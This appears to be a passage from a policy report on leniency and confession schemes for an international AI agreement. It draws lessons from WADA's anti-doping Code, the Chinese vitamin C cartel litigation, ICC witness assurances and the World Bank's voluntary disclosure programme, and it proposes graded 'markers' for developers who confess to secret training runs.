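Stepanova would have had a better argument against the part of the refusal that relied on her past ban. Signatories to the Code may not add rules that change the effect of its penalties, and refusing entry because of a completed ban looks much like extending it. They may still regulate matters unrelated to doping, but the IOC would have struggled to show that its objection was unrelated. The new rules would probably have improved her chances of competing in Rio without guaranteeing her a place.

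The agreement that forgives a confessor therefore has to list everything that could keep them out. For an AI company, relief from a fine would be of limited use if a ban on chip exports to its country still applied, or if regulators could cite the forgiven breach when they next considered its licence.

### The source of WADA's power

WADA's authority comes from sports organisations accepting the Code, including the IOC, international federations, national Olympic committees and national anti-doping agencies. They must copy the Code's articles on penalties, appeals and the binding effect of decisions into their own rules without changing the substance. An organisation may withdraw with six months' notice, but it then no longer counts as compliant. Few can accept that, because their athletes want to compete internationally.

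Governments are not part of this arrangement because most of them, according to the Code's commentary, can't be parties to a private document. They commit themselves through a separate UNESCO treaty, the International Convention against Doping in Sport. The Code does set out what sports organisations expect of governments, such as respecting the independence of national agencies and giving WADA access to samples and records. Those articles use "should", which the Code defines as encouragement, rather than the mandatory "shall".

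WADA therefore can't promise that a confessor will avoid prison. If an athlete admits to supplying drugs or reveals something the government regards as a state secret, the agreement would end the sporting ban, but a prosecutor could still bring charges. Without-prejudice talks don't prevent this, because they restrict the use of the athlete's words only in proceedings under the Code. An athlete can earn a shorter ban by helping the police, but the police don't have to offer anything in return when an athlete helps WADA.

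National legislation can fill part of the gap. The Rodchenkov Anti-Doping Act in the United States includes protection for whistleblowers. Travis Tygart, head of the American anti-doping agency, told Play the Game that this was partly because of the Stepanovs' experience. Australia's Parliament passed an Act in October 2026 to implement the new Code, according to Sport Integrity Australia's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards*. A country could use such a law to make prosecutors respect WADA's agreements, but the Code contains no request for governments to do so.

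An AI agreement between states could go further, since states can choose to bind their own courts and prosecutors. But it would lack WADA's main advantage, that every signatory depends on access to the same competitions. A government can carry out a secret training run without anyone else's permission, so the agreement would need some shared benefit that cheating states would lose. The supply of advanced chips is the most obvious candidate.

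### Rules on the independence of national agencies

Russia's doping scheme depended on an agency that was supposed to police doping. The 2027 Code has a new definition of independence for national anti-doping agencies. Each agency must have legal and organisational safeguards against interference in its work and must exclude anyone with a conflict of interest, including people who also work for a national sports body or a government department responsible for sport or anti-doping. WADA cites McLaren's investigation as proof that some organisations favour their own leading athletes.

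The tribunals that hear cases face similar restrictions. National sports organisations may not appoint the people who conduct hearings. Appeal panels must be independent of those organisations and of the agency that brought the case.

These rules would catch a deputy sports minister who also sat on the agency's board, but would do less about an intelligence officer who telephoned the laboratory. The ban on undue influence covers both, but only the minister's role would appear on an organisation chart. McLaren found that the FSB had been involved in the Russian case, and WADA would again need an insider to report that kind of interference.

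Another new rule makes it harder for an agency to drop a case quietly. It follows a dispute over how China's agency had handled positive tests by swimmers. If an agency wants to close a case after a positive test without following the normal procedure, for instance because it suspects contaminated food, it must now notify the athlete and seek an opinion from an independent expert, with copies to WADA and the other organisations that can appeal. The agency can reject the expert's advice, but if an appeal then establishes a violation, it must pay the other side's costs and may face penalties.

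The expert reviews one decision at a time and doesn't have to find that the agency acted in bad faith. The International Criminal Court's tests for sham national proceedings come closer to requiring such a finding. The expert's review is a sensible way to supervise a regulator whose motives are hard to prove, and an AI body could require a similar opinion before a national regulator closed an investigation into an undeclared data centre. But the rule only helps once there is a positive test for the agency to explain, and a confession sent only to a complicit agency leaves no comparable record.

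### Penalties for a complicit agency

WADA can seek penalties against a national agency that breaks the Code, but it first gives the agency time to correct the problem. If that fails, WADA issues a formal notice listing the alleged breaches, the proposed penalties and the conditions for readmission. The agency accepts the penalties unless it disputes the notice within 21 days. Disputes go to CAS, where WADA must show that its case is more likely than not to be right. Final decisions apply worldwide, and all signatories must enforce them.

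The penalties can escalate a long way beyond the agency:

- WADA can place the agency under special monitoring at the agency's own expense.
- An approved outside organisation can supervise the agency's work or take it over.
- The agency can lose funding or pay a fine.
- The country can lose the right to host international events or to have its flag and anthem at them.
- Event organisers can exclude the country's officials and, in some circumstances, its athletes.

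A takeover is the most useful of these for confessors, because somebody other than the accused agency would handle their cases. But it only works if the government tolerates it. If national law forbids an outside organisation from doing the work, the Code's alternative is to exclude the athletes the agency should have been testing, even though they may have had no part in the scheme.

Penalties would also come too late for a confessor, who would need protection from the first day. If the agency disputes the notice, no penalties take effect until CAS orders them, and the procedure gives the agency repeated warnings. In the meantime, it would normally keep its staff, its records and its authority over athletes. Retaliating against someone who reports in good faith is a violation that carries a ban of at least two years, but the threat of a sporting ban would hardly restrain a security service.

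Excluding athletes also creates a problem for the people whose evidence made the exclusion possible. The Code provides for exclusion when sporting integrity is at risk, but organisers must first consider letting athletes compete as neutrals if they can show that the agency's failures didn't affect them. That test suits a clean athlete who trained abroad, but an athlete who took the drugs and then exposed the scheme has to make a different case, because she admits the scheme affected her. Stepanova therefore needed a special exception, which the IOC refused.

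## The vitamin C cartel: companies that said their government ordered it

Stepanova accused Russian officials of protecting a scheme she had taken part in. Four Chinese vitamin C manufacturers also held their government responsible for their conduct, but they did so to defeat a lawsuit, and the government supported them. American buyers had sued them in January 2005 for agreeing to raise prices and restrict supply. The companies barely disputed the agreements and argued that Chinese law had required them. A jury rejected that defence in 2013, but an appeal court dismissed the case in 2021.

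### Prices agreed under a ministry's supervision

By 2001 Chinese suppliers had about 60% of the world market for vitamin C, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Animal Sci. Prods. v. Hebei Welcome Pharma. Co. Ltd* (2021). They had also undercut one another until the export price fell below $2.80 a kilogram. In November 2001 the four manufacturers met at a chamber of commerce that China's commerce ministry supervised, according to a 2011 ruling by the trial judge, Brian Cogan, reprinted with Animal Science Products' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2022). By a show of hands, they agreed to charge $3 from January and to limit their 2002 exports to 35,500 tons.

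It was unclear whether the state required such agreements, because the rules changed soon afterwards. Under rules from 1997, exporters had to join the chamber's vitamin C subcommittee and charge the price it set. China replaced these rules in 2002, shortly after joining the World Trade Organization (WTO). Exporters then had to submit their contracts to the chamber, which stamped those that met a minimum price the industry had agreed. Customs officers were supposed to turn away goods without the stamp. But the subcommittee's new charter described membership as voluntary and let members resign freely.

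The minimum was usually $3.35 a kilogram, though the companies sometimes tried to set it much higher. In June 2003, as the price fell from a peak of about $15, they agreed on a minimum of $9.20, but within weeks every manufacturer was quoting less.

### The ministry's statement and the verdict

In June 2006 the ministry filed a brief in support of the companies, the Chinese government's first official appearance in an American court. It said the government had insisted that exporters agree on prices but had not chosen the prices itself. In 2009 it added that "self-discipline", the industry's usual term for these agreements, was a form of regulation, and that companies could lose their right to export if they refused to take part.

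This was hard to reconcile with China's 2002 statement to the WTO that it had stopped administering vitamin C exports. The 2006 brief also cited some of the repealed rules as if they were still in force. Cogan thought the ministry's account read like "a carefully crafted and phrased litigation position" and let the case go to trial.

By the time the jury began deliberating, only Hebei Welcome and its parent company were still defendants. Jiangshan had settled for $10.5 million, Weisheng for $22.5 million and Northeast for $500,000. On 14 March 2013 the jury found that the two remaining companies had not proved that the government "actually compelled" their conduct. It set damages at $54.1 million, which American antitrust law triples. After adjustments for settlements and legal fees, the judgment came to $147,831,471.03.

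The Second Circuit, the federal appeal court for New York, overturned the judgment in September 2016. It held that when a foreign government takes part in a case, an American court must accept any reasonable account it gives of its own law. The buyers appealed to the Supreme Court with the support of the US government, and won by nine votes to nil on 14 June 2018. A court should give a foreign government's account "respectful consideration" but need not treat it as conclusive, according to SCOTUSblog's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*. The weight it deserves depends on several considerations:

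- how clear, thorough and well supported the account is
- the context in which the government gives it, and for what purpose
- how transparent the country's legal system is
- the role and authority of the official or body giving it
- whether it matches what the government has said before

Howe (2018) pointed out in *Opinion analysis* that the justices did not decide whether Chinese law had required the price-fixing. They returned that question to the lower courts.

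### Compulsion and comity

The companies relied mainly on two doctrines. Foreign sovereign compulsion excuses a company when a foreign government left it no real choice. Comity is the respect one country's courts show for another country's law, and it can lead a court to decline to apply its own country's law. The trial court treated the two doctrines as nearly the same, but the Second Circuit separated them.

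| | Foreign sovereign compulsion | Comity, as the Second Circuit applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | The pressure on the company | The foreign state's authority over its own affairs |
| What the company must show | A government order to break American law, with a significant risk of severe penalties for refusing | That it could not obey both countries' laws |
| Conduct covered | Only what the government compelled | Can include conduct that left the company some choice about how to comply |
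| What else may count | Whether the company tried in good faith to comply with American law | Nationality, where the conduct took place, harm to American commerce, foreign relations and other factors |

If a government requires illegal conduct but never punishes anyone for refusing, a company would probably fail the compulsion test but could still succeed on comity.

On 10 August 2021 the Second Circuit dismissed the case on comity grounds, by two votes to one. The majority took the Chinese rules at face value and concluded that they required the companies to coordinate market prices as well as the minimum price. In its view, patchy enforcement didn't change what the law required. The majority did not decide whether the companies had been compelled, partly because that would have meant predicting how severely China would have punished a company that refused.

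Judge Wesley, dissenting, argued that the companies could have obeyed both countries' laws by resigning from the subcommittee, or at least by not colluding on prices above $3.35. He had the stronger argument about the higher prices. Wang Qi, a Jiangshan executive, had testified that nobody outside the company ordered it to charge more than the minimum. The buyers' expert had calculated the damages on the assumption that China would have enforced a $3.35 floor, so the award didn't penalise the companies for respecting it. But the dismissal stands, because on 3 October 2022 the Supreme Court refused to hear the case again (U.S. Supreme Court docket, 2022).

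### Why a company under orders might stay silent

Three manufacturers paid a total of $33.5 million to settle. Hebei Welcome and its parent blamed the state instead of settling, which put more than four times that amount at risk, and they ended up owing nothing on the judgment.

A developer that expected the same treatment would have less reason to confess to a secret training run. The developer would keep the benefits if nobody found the run, and if inspectors found it, the developer could still plead that its government had ordered the run.

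In a November 2005 email, Wang Qi acknowledged that setting prices together was "a kind of monopoly" but saw no need to worry, since the ministry was supporting the companies in court. Even if they lost, he wrote, the government "would take the foremost part of responsibility". He also thought the companies should do many things more secretly. This is only one executive's opinion, but it suggests that a company can count on its government's protection and still become more secretive.

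EU fining rules could also weaken the incentive to confess, though less strongly. The European Commission may reduce a company's fine if a public authority authorised or encouraged the infringement, according to a guide by the law firm Skadden (2015). This reduction is separate from leniency, so a company can seek it without confessing. An AI agreement could avoid the problem by accepting state orders as an excuse only from companies that had disclosed those orders before inspectors found the breach.

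The vitamin C case can't show how many confessions would be prevented by letting companies argue that their government ordered the conduct. It was a private suit for damages, and none of the companies was applying for leniency. The US Department of Justice never brought criminal charges against them, so they had no prosecution to escape. Leniency would not have ended the buyers' claims either, because US policy requires recipients to make their best efforts to compensate the people they harmed.

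### When the government denies the order

The defence worked because China vouched for the companies, defending an export policy that it had partly set out in published rules. A government that had secretly ordered a training run would admit its own breach by vouching for the developer, so it would have good reason to deny the order and claim that the developer had acted alone. The developer would then lose its excuse, and its confession would contradict the official account. A developer that foresaw this might confess early, while it still had the documents to prove who gave the order.

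Governments can also change their account to suit the audience. The Second Circuit thought it plausible that China had exaggerated its reforms when describing them to the WTO, and recognised that the ministry had a motive to exaggerate in court how much it controlled exporters. An AI body could assess a government's denial using the Supreme Court's considerations, especially whether the denial is consistent with the government's earlier statements.

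The Second Circuit's method would be less useful, because a secret order has no published text to read at face value. An AI body would need the kind of evidence that Cogan examined, such as minutes, emails and records of what happened to companies that disobeyed. It would also have less reason to excuse the developer out of comity if the state had joined the agreement, because that would mean respecting an order the state had promised not to give.

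A regulator might be unable to penalize even a foreign government that admitted giving the order, because states generally have broad immunity from penalties under one another's laws. The buyers sued only companies, and the Second Circuit doubted that China would tolerate enforcement even against the companies. Chinese law forbids Chinese courts to enforce foreign judgments that violate China's sovereignty, security or public interest.

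This changes what an authority gains by granting immunity. In an ordinary cartel, the authority can forgive one member and fine the rest. If a government directed a single developer, a foreign regulator that forgave the developer might have nobody left to fine. The confession would still be valuable if it led to an inspection or to sanctions under the agreement.

### Participants who coerced others

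Leniency programmes deny immunity to coercers because a powerful company could otherwise pressure its rivals into a cartel and then escape punishment by reporting them.

The American rule is stricter than the European one because it excludes leaders as well as coercers. The U.S. Department of Justice applies it to both companies and individuals, and extends it to the originator of a scheme. The European Commission's 2006 Leniency Notice has no separate bar on leaders. According to EUbusiness (2009), even a coercer may receive a smaller fine if its evidence adds significant value, and could save up to half if it was first in line for a reduction.

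Neither rule was written for governments, but the same reasoning applies to them. A government that ordered a secret training run and then reported the developer should not receive immunity for exposing a breach it caused. But denying immunity would be too harsh on a new administration that revealed its predecessor's project. Allowing a reduced penalty, as the EU does, would at least give that administration some reason to come forward.

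The developer's position is harder to judge. The rule excludes participants who coerce others, so a company that acted under pressure can still qualify. The argument for treating the company as a victim is strongest if the government could have revoked its licence or jailed its managers. Punishing such a company would do little to deter the government, and the company's managers may know who gave the order. The ministry presented the vitamin manufacturers in much the same way. Employees of two manufacturers also testified that, after Weisheng pulled out of an earlier plan, the chamber forced it to join a production shutdown in June 2004.

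But a company can also join a profitable arrangement willingly and later describe it as an order. ITIF (2018), an American technology think tank, accused China of having "systematically abused" the compulsion doctrine to support its companies. ITIF was wrong to report that the Supreme Court had found the manufacturers in breach of antitrust law, but there was evidence for its suspicion. The head of the subcommittee admitted that no company was ever punished for charging less than $3.35, according to Animal Science Products. Wang Qi and other witnesses said that the chamber had forced Weisheng to join the shutdown, but in a report he wrote at the time, Wang had said that Weisheng joined because its production line had problems.

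Both descriptions can fit the same company. The vitamin manufacturers may have had to respect a minimum price, but they chose to aim for $9.20. A choice like that should count heavily against a company that pleads state orders as a defence. It should matter much less if the company applies for leniency, because most cartel members take part willingly and authorities offer them immunity anyway. A developer that lobbied for a secret state contract may also have better evidence than one that signed reluctantly, since it took part in the negotiations. The American rule could still exclude that developer as the project's originator, which would be a poor result for an AI body that needed to know who had approved the run.

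A better reason to refuse immunity would be that the developer had coerced others, for example by threatening to ruin a chip supplier that wanted to withdraw. A developer that passed on its government's threats in this way would lose immunity under either programme, even though it had been coerced itself. The EU's rule would still give it a reason to hand over the government's order.

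## The International Criminal Court and the World Bank: promises that bind only their maker

A person who confesses to acting on government orders may have to return home to a prosecutor who works for that government. WADA can make national anti-doping agencies honour its deals, but many international bodies can forgive only the penalties they impose themselves. The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, can promise a witness not to use their testimony against them. The World Bank, which lends to the governments of developing countries, can promise not to ban a company from the contracts it finances. Neither promise stops a national prosecutor from bringing charges, so both institutions try to hide the confessor from governments. The Court also has a test for when a state has lost its claim to try a case first.

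### What the Court can promise a witness

The people who can prove that a minister ordered a massacre have often helped to carry it out. Under Rule 74 of the International Criminal Court's *Rules of Procedure and Evidence*, a witness at trial may object to answering a question that might incriminate them. The judges can still require an answer, but only after giving two assurances:

- The Court will keep the evidence confidential and will not disclose it to the public or to any state.
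- The Court will not use the evidence, directly or indirectly, to prosecute the witness, except for offences against the Court itself, such as lying under oath.

International Criminal Court judges decide witness by witness whether to give an assurance, after hearing the Prosecutor's views in private. They consider how important the evidence is, whether anyone else could provide it, what crime it might reveal and how well they can protect the witness. If they refuse an assurance, they can't force the witness to answer. If they give one, they hear the testimony behind closed doors, seal the record and warn everyone present that the Court can punish a leak. In one order, the judges gave these assurances to two witnesses, identified only as D-0529 and D-0111, partly because of their alleged roles in the events.

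Under Article 93(2) of the Rome Statute, the Court's founding treaty, the Court may assure witnesses that it will not prosecute or detain them for anything they did before leaving the country they travelled from (CJAD, *Rome Statute Art. 93(2)*, University of Nottingham database). This helps a witness who fears that the Court will arrest them on arrival over evidence it already has. But the article covers only action "by the Court", so the witness's own government could still arrest them when they return.

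Unlike a leniency programme, Rule 74 doesn't offer witnesses protection in return for coming forward first, and the judges can make a reluctant witness testify. *The Right of Non-Self-Incrimination of Witnesses Before the ICC* (2004), a law journal article, casts doubt on whether the rule is compatible with the principle that nobody has to accuse themselves. The objection is strongest for a witness whose government might prosecute them, because the Court would force them to speak but couldn't control what happened if their testimony got out.

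Witnesses' names and testimony could get out through the defendant, who normally hears the testimony along with the defence lawyers. The Prosecutor must also give the defence the names and earlier statements of prosecution witnesses before the trial, subject to protective measures. If the defendant is a former minister with friends still in office, the government might learn who testified. Retaliating against a witness is a crime under Article 70 of the Statute, but the Court has no police force and would need a state to arrest the offender.

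A defendant is better protected than a witness from prosecution in other courts. Under Article 20, once the Court has convicted or acquitted someone of a crime, no other court may try that person for the same crime. An assurance under Rule 74 does not prevent another court from trying the witness, so an officer who helped the Court convict a general could still face trial at home for the massacre they both took part in.

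### When national proceedings come first

The Rome Statute gives states the first opportunity to prosecute, a principle called complementarity. Under Article 17, the Court must leave a case alone if a state with jurisdiction is investigating or prosecuting it, or has investigated and decided not to prosecute. The exception is for a state that is unwilling or unable to act genuinely. A state is unwilling if any of the following is true:

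- It is holding the proceedings, or has made its decision, in order to shield the person from criminal responsibility.
- It has delayed without justification, in a way that is inconsistent with an intent to bring the person to justice.
- Its proceedings are not independent or impartial, and are inconsistent with that same intent.

The Court can also take a case when a state can't prosecute because its justice system has collapsed or is unavailable. Article 20 applies the shielding test to finished trials too, so a sham acquittal doesn't prevent a second trial in The Hague. If no state has investigated, the Court can proceed without judging anyone's motives.

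The Court's own judges decide whether a state meets the test. The Court has to justify taking priority, and the state gets a chance to answer, whereas the European Commission can take a cartel case from a national authority without finding any fault.

Article 18 sets the timetable when a member state refers a situation to the Court or the Prosecutor opens an investigation independently:

1. The Prosecutor notifies all member states, and any other state that would normally have jurisdiction.
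2. A state has one month to reply that it is investigating and to ask the Prosecutor to defer to it. It may request more information, but the Court's rules don't extend the deadline while it waits.
3. The Prosecutor must defer unless the pre-trial judges authorise the Court's investigation. The state receives a summary of the grounds for the Prosecutor's application and may submit observations.
4. If the Prosecutor defers, they can review that decision after six months, or earlier if circumstances change significantly because the state has become unwilling or unable to investigate.

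A guilty government could use the notice to find informants and destroy records. Article 18 therefore allows the Prosecutor to notify states confidentially, and to limit what they learn when necessary to protect people, preserve evidence or stop suspects from fleeing. While deferral is pending, the Prosecutor can also ask the judges for permission to collect evidence that might otherwise disappear. The judges hear that request in private, without the state.

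These safeguards can hide an informant's name, but the notice must still describe the suspected crimes in enough detail for a state to tell whether it is investigating the same acts. If only a few officers knew about those acts, the description might be enough to identify the informant.

### The al-Senussi case

Abdullah al-Senussi was the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi's intelligence chief. In June 2011 the Court issued a warrant for his arrest over attacks on civilians in Benghazi during that year's uprising. Mauritania handed him over to Libya's new government in September 2012, and in April 2013 Libya asked the Court to leave the case to Libyan judges. Libya relied on Article 19, which allows a state to challenge a particular case. The one-month deadline in Article 18 didn't apply because the UN Security Council had referred Libya to the Court.

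Al-Senussi's lawyers wanted the trial in The Hague. They argued that Libya could not try him fairly and pointed out that he had no lawyer there. On 11 October 2013 the pre-trial judges ruled for Libya, finding that it was taking concrete steps to investigate the same case and was neither unwilling nor unable to pursue it. They had ruled the other way in May on Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam, partly because Libya couldn't get custody of him from the militia that held him.

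The Appeals Chamber upheld the al-Senussi ruling on 24 July 2014. It held that the test for unwillingness mainly concerns proceedings that help a suspect evade justice. Violations of the suspect's rights count only if they are so serious that the proceedings can't deliver any genuine form of justice. A year later, a court in Tripoli sentenced al-Senussi to death.

He was a defendant resisting a trial at home, and had not confessed to anyone in return for protection. But the reasoning matters to confessors because the kind of bad faith the judges look for is a state being too lenient with the accused. A person who has exposed their government fears a prosecutor who is too eager, and a government that charged that person would look willing to prosecute.

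The test could also count against a state that made a deal in good faith. If national prosecutors gave an officer immunity in return for evidence against a general, they would be deciding not to prosecute a guilty person. The judges would probably see that the purpose was to prosecute the general, but Article 17 has no exception for leniency. Any body that borrowed the test, including one for AI, would need to distinguish deals that help an investigation from deals that suppress it.

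A finding of shielding allows the Court to go ahead with its own case, but it doesn't cancel the state's power to prosecute other people, including the Court's witnesses.

### The World Bank's disclosure programme

The World Bank's main penalty is debarment, a public ban on winning the contracts it finances. The Bank can't imprison anyone or order a search. According to the Bank's information note on its sanctions, the standard penalty is a ban of at least three years, which ends only if the company meets certain conditions. Under an agreement signed in April 2010, four other development banks normally enforce any World Bank debarment of more than a year.

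A company can avoid this by confessing. The World Bank launched its Voluntary Disclosure Program on 1 August 2006, when it had already debarred more than 330 firms and individuals (World Bank, 2006). Companies, non-governmental organisations and individuals may join unless the Bank is actively investigating them.

The World Bank's *Voluntary Disclosure Program (VDP) Terms & Conditions*, also from August 2006, set out what participants must do. A participant signs first and then discloses its past misconduct in stages.

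| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Listing every Bank-supported contract of the past five years | 30 days from signing |
| Sorting the contracts into tainted and untainted | 60 days from the Bank's approval of the list |
| Agreeing a plan for the internal investigation | 90 days from the Bank's receipt of the sorted list |
| Investigating and delivering a full report | Six months, unless the plan sets another period |
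| Verification by the Bank, starting with up to 30% of the tainted contracts | 12 months, which the Bank can extend |
| Annual reviews by an outside monitor | Three years |
| A final period without misconduct | Two years |

The Bank also has 30 days to review the first list, so the whole process could last about seven years. The participant pays for the internal investigation, the monitor and the outside costs of verification.

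In return, the Bank promises not to sanction misconduct that the participant discloses, provided it took place before signing. The Bank can still bring its own contractual claims against the company. Signing works rather like obtaining a marker, since the company secures its position before it has assembled the evidence. But a cartel member that fails to perfect a marker usually loses only its place, whereas a company that signs the Bank's terms and then hides information faces a mandatory ten-year ban. The same penalty applies if its managers return to bribery. The company first has 30 days to answer the accusation, and a sanctions board makes the final decision.

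The programme has no ranking, so two companies that bribed the same official could both enter and both avoid debarment. They still have a reason to hurry, because a participant may not withhold the names of others involved. If the first company's disclosures lead the Bank to investigate the second, the second can no longer enter. An authority can make partners in a scheme compete to confess without keeping a formal queue, though a company that doesn't know whether an investigation has begun can't be sure it is still eligible.

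### Keeping the participant's name from governments

The Bank's member governments own it, and their representatives sit on its board. The terms normally let the Bank's integrity department share the fact that a company has joined the programme only with lawyers and the Bank's president, not with board members. The exceptions include disclosures that the law requires and cases in which the Bank moves to punish a breach.

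The Bank may still use what the company tells it, including by passing information to a member government. It must then make its best efforts to eliminate the risk that anyone will identify the company or its employees as the source. It must also give the company at least 14 days' written notice of which government will receive the information and what kind of information it is. If advance notice isn't practicable, the Bank can give notice when it discloses the information. The company can object, but the Bank makes the final decision.

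The protection is weakest in the cases governments most need to hear about. The Bank gives governments the names of officials who took bribes and asks the governments to act, according to CorpWatch's *Firms admit paying bribes in World Bank program*. An official who took money from only one contractor will know at once who confessed. If that official's superiors shared the money, two weeks' notice might give the company time to move its staff to safety but not to close its business there. The Bank warns in its terms that it can't provide witness protection for employees or their families.

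Secrecy can also weaken the Bank's cases against other companies. Under the World Bank's *Sanctions Proceedings and Settlements in Bank Financed Projects* (2023), an accused company normally sees the evidence against it. The official who reviews the accusations may withhold evidence if revealing it would break a promise to a participant in the programme, but only if the accused can still mount a meaningful defence. Otherwise the investigators may have to withdraw the evidence or drop the case. The rule is fair, but if a confession is the only proof of a scheme, the Bank may be unable to use it without exposing the confessor.

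### The risk of national prosecution

Participants in the programme avoid an administrative penalty from the World Bank but remain liable under national law. The programme's acting manager, Pascale Dubois, explained this in a 2006 World Bank blog post, *Voluntary disclosure to fight corruption*, correcting journalists and others who had called it an offer of immunity.

In October 2009 the Bank's integrity chief met an official from Britain's Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major corruption. They discussed the office's investigation of a company that had also applied to the disclosure programme, according to a World Bank press release (2009). The release didn't name the company, but the British investigators obviously knew which one it was. The company may have told them about its application or agreed to the discussion. Even so, a cautious lawyer reading the release would have wondered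 how far the Bank's promise of confidentiality applied when it talked to friendly prosecutors.

The programme excludes companies under investigation by the Bank but not those under investigation by a state, so a company could be writing a full report on its bribes for the Bank while defending itself against a national prosecutor who wanted the same facts. The terms contain no promise that the report would stay out of a criminal trial. They allow disclosure when the law requires it, and they preserve the Bank's legal immunities, which might help it resist a demand for documents. A prosecutor could instead demand the company's own copies.

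The table sets out what each promise leaves open.

| Promise | What the institution gives up | What a state can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 74 assurance | Using the testimony against the witness | Prosecute the witness with evidence from elsewhere, or with testimony that leaks |
| Article 93(2) assurance | Prosecuting or detaining the witness for earlier acts | Arrest the witness at home |
| World Bank disclosure programme | Debarring the participant for disclosed misconduct | Prosecute the company and its managers |

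A company might accept the remaining risk if it depended on development contracts and worked in countries that rarely prosecuted bribery. It would be much less tempted if it expected a large fine or prison sentences for its managers. The Bank's offer is therefore more attractive where national authorities are weaker. But those authorities may also prosecute selectively. Søreide, Gröning and Wandall (2016), in *An Efficient Anticorruption Sanctions Regime?*, point out that the Bank relies on national law enforcement and can't count on its support when senior politicians or officials are under suspicion. A government that ignores most bribery could still prosecute a company that reported a minister, to deter others from doing the same.

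The Bank has little leverage over that government. Its policy is not to sanction member governments, or officials acting in their official capacity. It can suspend or cancel loans, but Søreide and her colleagues found that it seldom does, and it mostly sanctions suppliers. If it forgives the supplier, it may therefore have nobody left to sanction.

### Whether the programme worked

Participants did come forward. In the article that CorpWatch republished, Dubois, who managed the programme, told a reporter that it had replaced hearsay with evidence. Her view is hard to check because there is no readily available public count of participants, tainted contracts or resulting prosecutions. The Bank doesn't name participants because of confidentiality, but it could publish totals without identifying anyone.

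It is also unclear whether the programme still accepts applicants. The Bank's 2023 procedures still include penalties for breaching the programme's terms and protections for evidence that participants provide, but those rules would be necessary for existing participants even if nobody new could join. The World Bank's *Integrity Vice Presidency* page lists policy documents, including the sanctions procedures and the Bank's agreement with other development banks, but doesn't mention the programme. This is weak evidence that the programme has closed, since the list may be incomplete.

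### Secrecy or a finding of bad faith

Secrecy can protect a confessor sooner than a court ruling can. The Bank can keep a company's name secret from the day the company signs, without accusing any government. A finding that a state is shielding somebody requires evidence about motives and takes time. Libya's challenge in the al-Senussi case lasted almost 16 months, including the appeal. A confessor who depended on such a ruling for safety could be in prison well before the judges made it.

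Secrecy protects a confessor while investigators follow leads, but it becomes hard to maintain once they need to confront the accused with the evidence. A public finding that national authorities are acting in bad faith can still stand after everyone knows who confessed.

States can resent secrecy for good reasons as well as selfish ones. A government that receives the name of a corrupt official but not the company that paid him lacks the best witness for a prosecution, and may fairly ask how it can take the action the Bank requests. Governments that distrust one another will also wonder what an international body is hiding from them. That worry is the reason for the sharing rule in Scher and colleagues' draft AI agreement. The Bank's 14-day notice procedure is a sensible compromise for ordinary corruption because it lets the Bank share evidence without automatically sharing the source, but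 it depends on the Bank judging correctly which governments it can trust.

A finding of bad faith is harder for a government to forgive. Søreide and her colleagues observe that if the Bank voices suspicions of corruption too loudly, it may endanger its cooperation with a government and the health or education programmes that depend on that cooperation. The International Criminal Court faces a similar problem, since it needs states to arrest suspects and states can leave the Court. The Philippines announced its withdrawal in March 2018, a month after the Court's Prosecutor began a preliminary examination of killings in the country's anti-drug campaign. At that point, no judge had ruled on whether the country's own investigations were genuine.

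The Court can sometimes avoid accusing a state of shielding somebody, because it needs no finding about motives when the state hasn't investigated at all. A failure to investigate is much easier to establish than an intention to shield, and less insulting to announce. But this doesn't help a confessor whose government has opened a case against them, because the dispute is then about why the government did so.

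## A shared queue for AI, worked through

The International Criminal Court and the World Bank can't stop a national prosecutor because states never gave them that power. The founders of an AI agreement could give it to their international body. The rules set out here are an original design that draws on the cartel, anti-doping and criminal cases. No government or treaty draft has proposed them, and all the figures in the examples are illustrative.

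### Four strengths of marker

A treaty could oblige national authorities to respect the international AI body's markers to different degrees.

| Marker | What the treaty must contain | What national law must contain | What a national authority can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only | A common form, a shared log and secrecy rules | Permission to receive notices and keep them from the public | Use its own dates and refuse leniency |
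| Date-carrying | A duty to accept the body's date, a rule on what the date covers, and a deadline for perfecting | A leniency programme that accepts outside dates | Refuse leniency on the merits |
| Binding unless the authority objects in time | A deadline for objections, a closed list of grounds, and a panel to review them | Power for one named authority to commit the others | Refuse on a listed ground before the deadline |
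| Fully binding | A list of the penalties that end, and a tribunal to enforce the promise | A statute that ends those penalties once the body certifies the marker | Punish only what the list leaves out |

Notices would be the easiest to introduce because they change nobody's rights. They would also have the least effect, since DHL lost first place in the queue in Italy even though the European Commission already held its application. Even notices depend on trust. In a joint report on cooperation between competition authorities, OECD/ICN (2021) still called for more trust and fewer legal barriers.

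A date-carrying marker works only if each country has a queue in which to record the date. The AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU don't provide one. Their legislatures would have to create leniency programmes before they could recognise dates from other queues.

The objection procedure would shift the burden of persuasion from the developer to the authorities. Suppose the international body certifies a perfected marker on 1 March and gives authorities until 31 March to object. They may object only if the developer lied, withheld evidence, continued the breach without permission or coerced others. An authority that doesn't object by the deadline accepts the marker, so the developer doesn't have to persuade each regulator separately. But if a state ordered the breach, its regulator will probably object at once, so the treaty would have to disqualify that regulator or let the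 review panel overrule it. Authorities also can't assess a confession they haven't seen, which makes this marker hard to combine with secrecy.

A fully binding marker gives a developer the most certainty, but it also extends the body's mistakes to every country. If the body forgave a developer that had hidden half its breach, they would all have to honour the decision until a tribunal cancelled it. WADA's decisions already bind sports organisations around the world, but governments would be more reluctant to let an international official cancel criminal charges.

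### Prosecutors, American states and private claims

A regulator honouring a marker can promise only what it controls. According to a Justice Department paper, an American leniency letter binds only the department's Antitrust Division, so another prosecuting agency could charge the applicant with additional offences. In Germany and Poland, companies could get immunity for rigging bids while the individuals involved still faced criminal charges, according to the OECD's 2018 paper.

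A secret training run might involve smuggled chips or false statements to investors, which an AI regulator may have no power to prosecute. A binding marker would therefore have to list those offences, and national law would have to require the prosecutors responsible for them to honour it. This would take away some of the prosecutors' independence from ministers, which is a safeguard against governments that want to excuse their friends.

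The United States could join the treaty and still leave the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois free to seek penalties. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty commitment isn't binding domestic law unless Congress passes a statute to implement it or the treaty takes effect without one. The safest solution would be a federal statute that expressly required states to honour the marker. Otherwise, each state would have to agree to recognise it.

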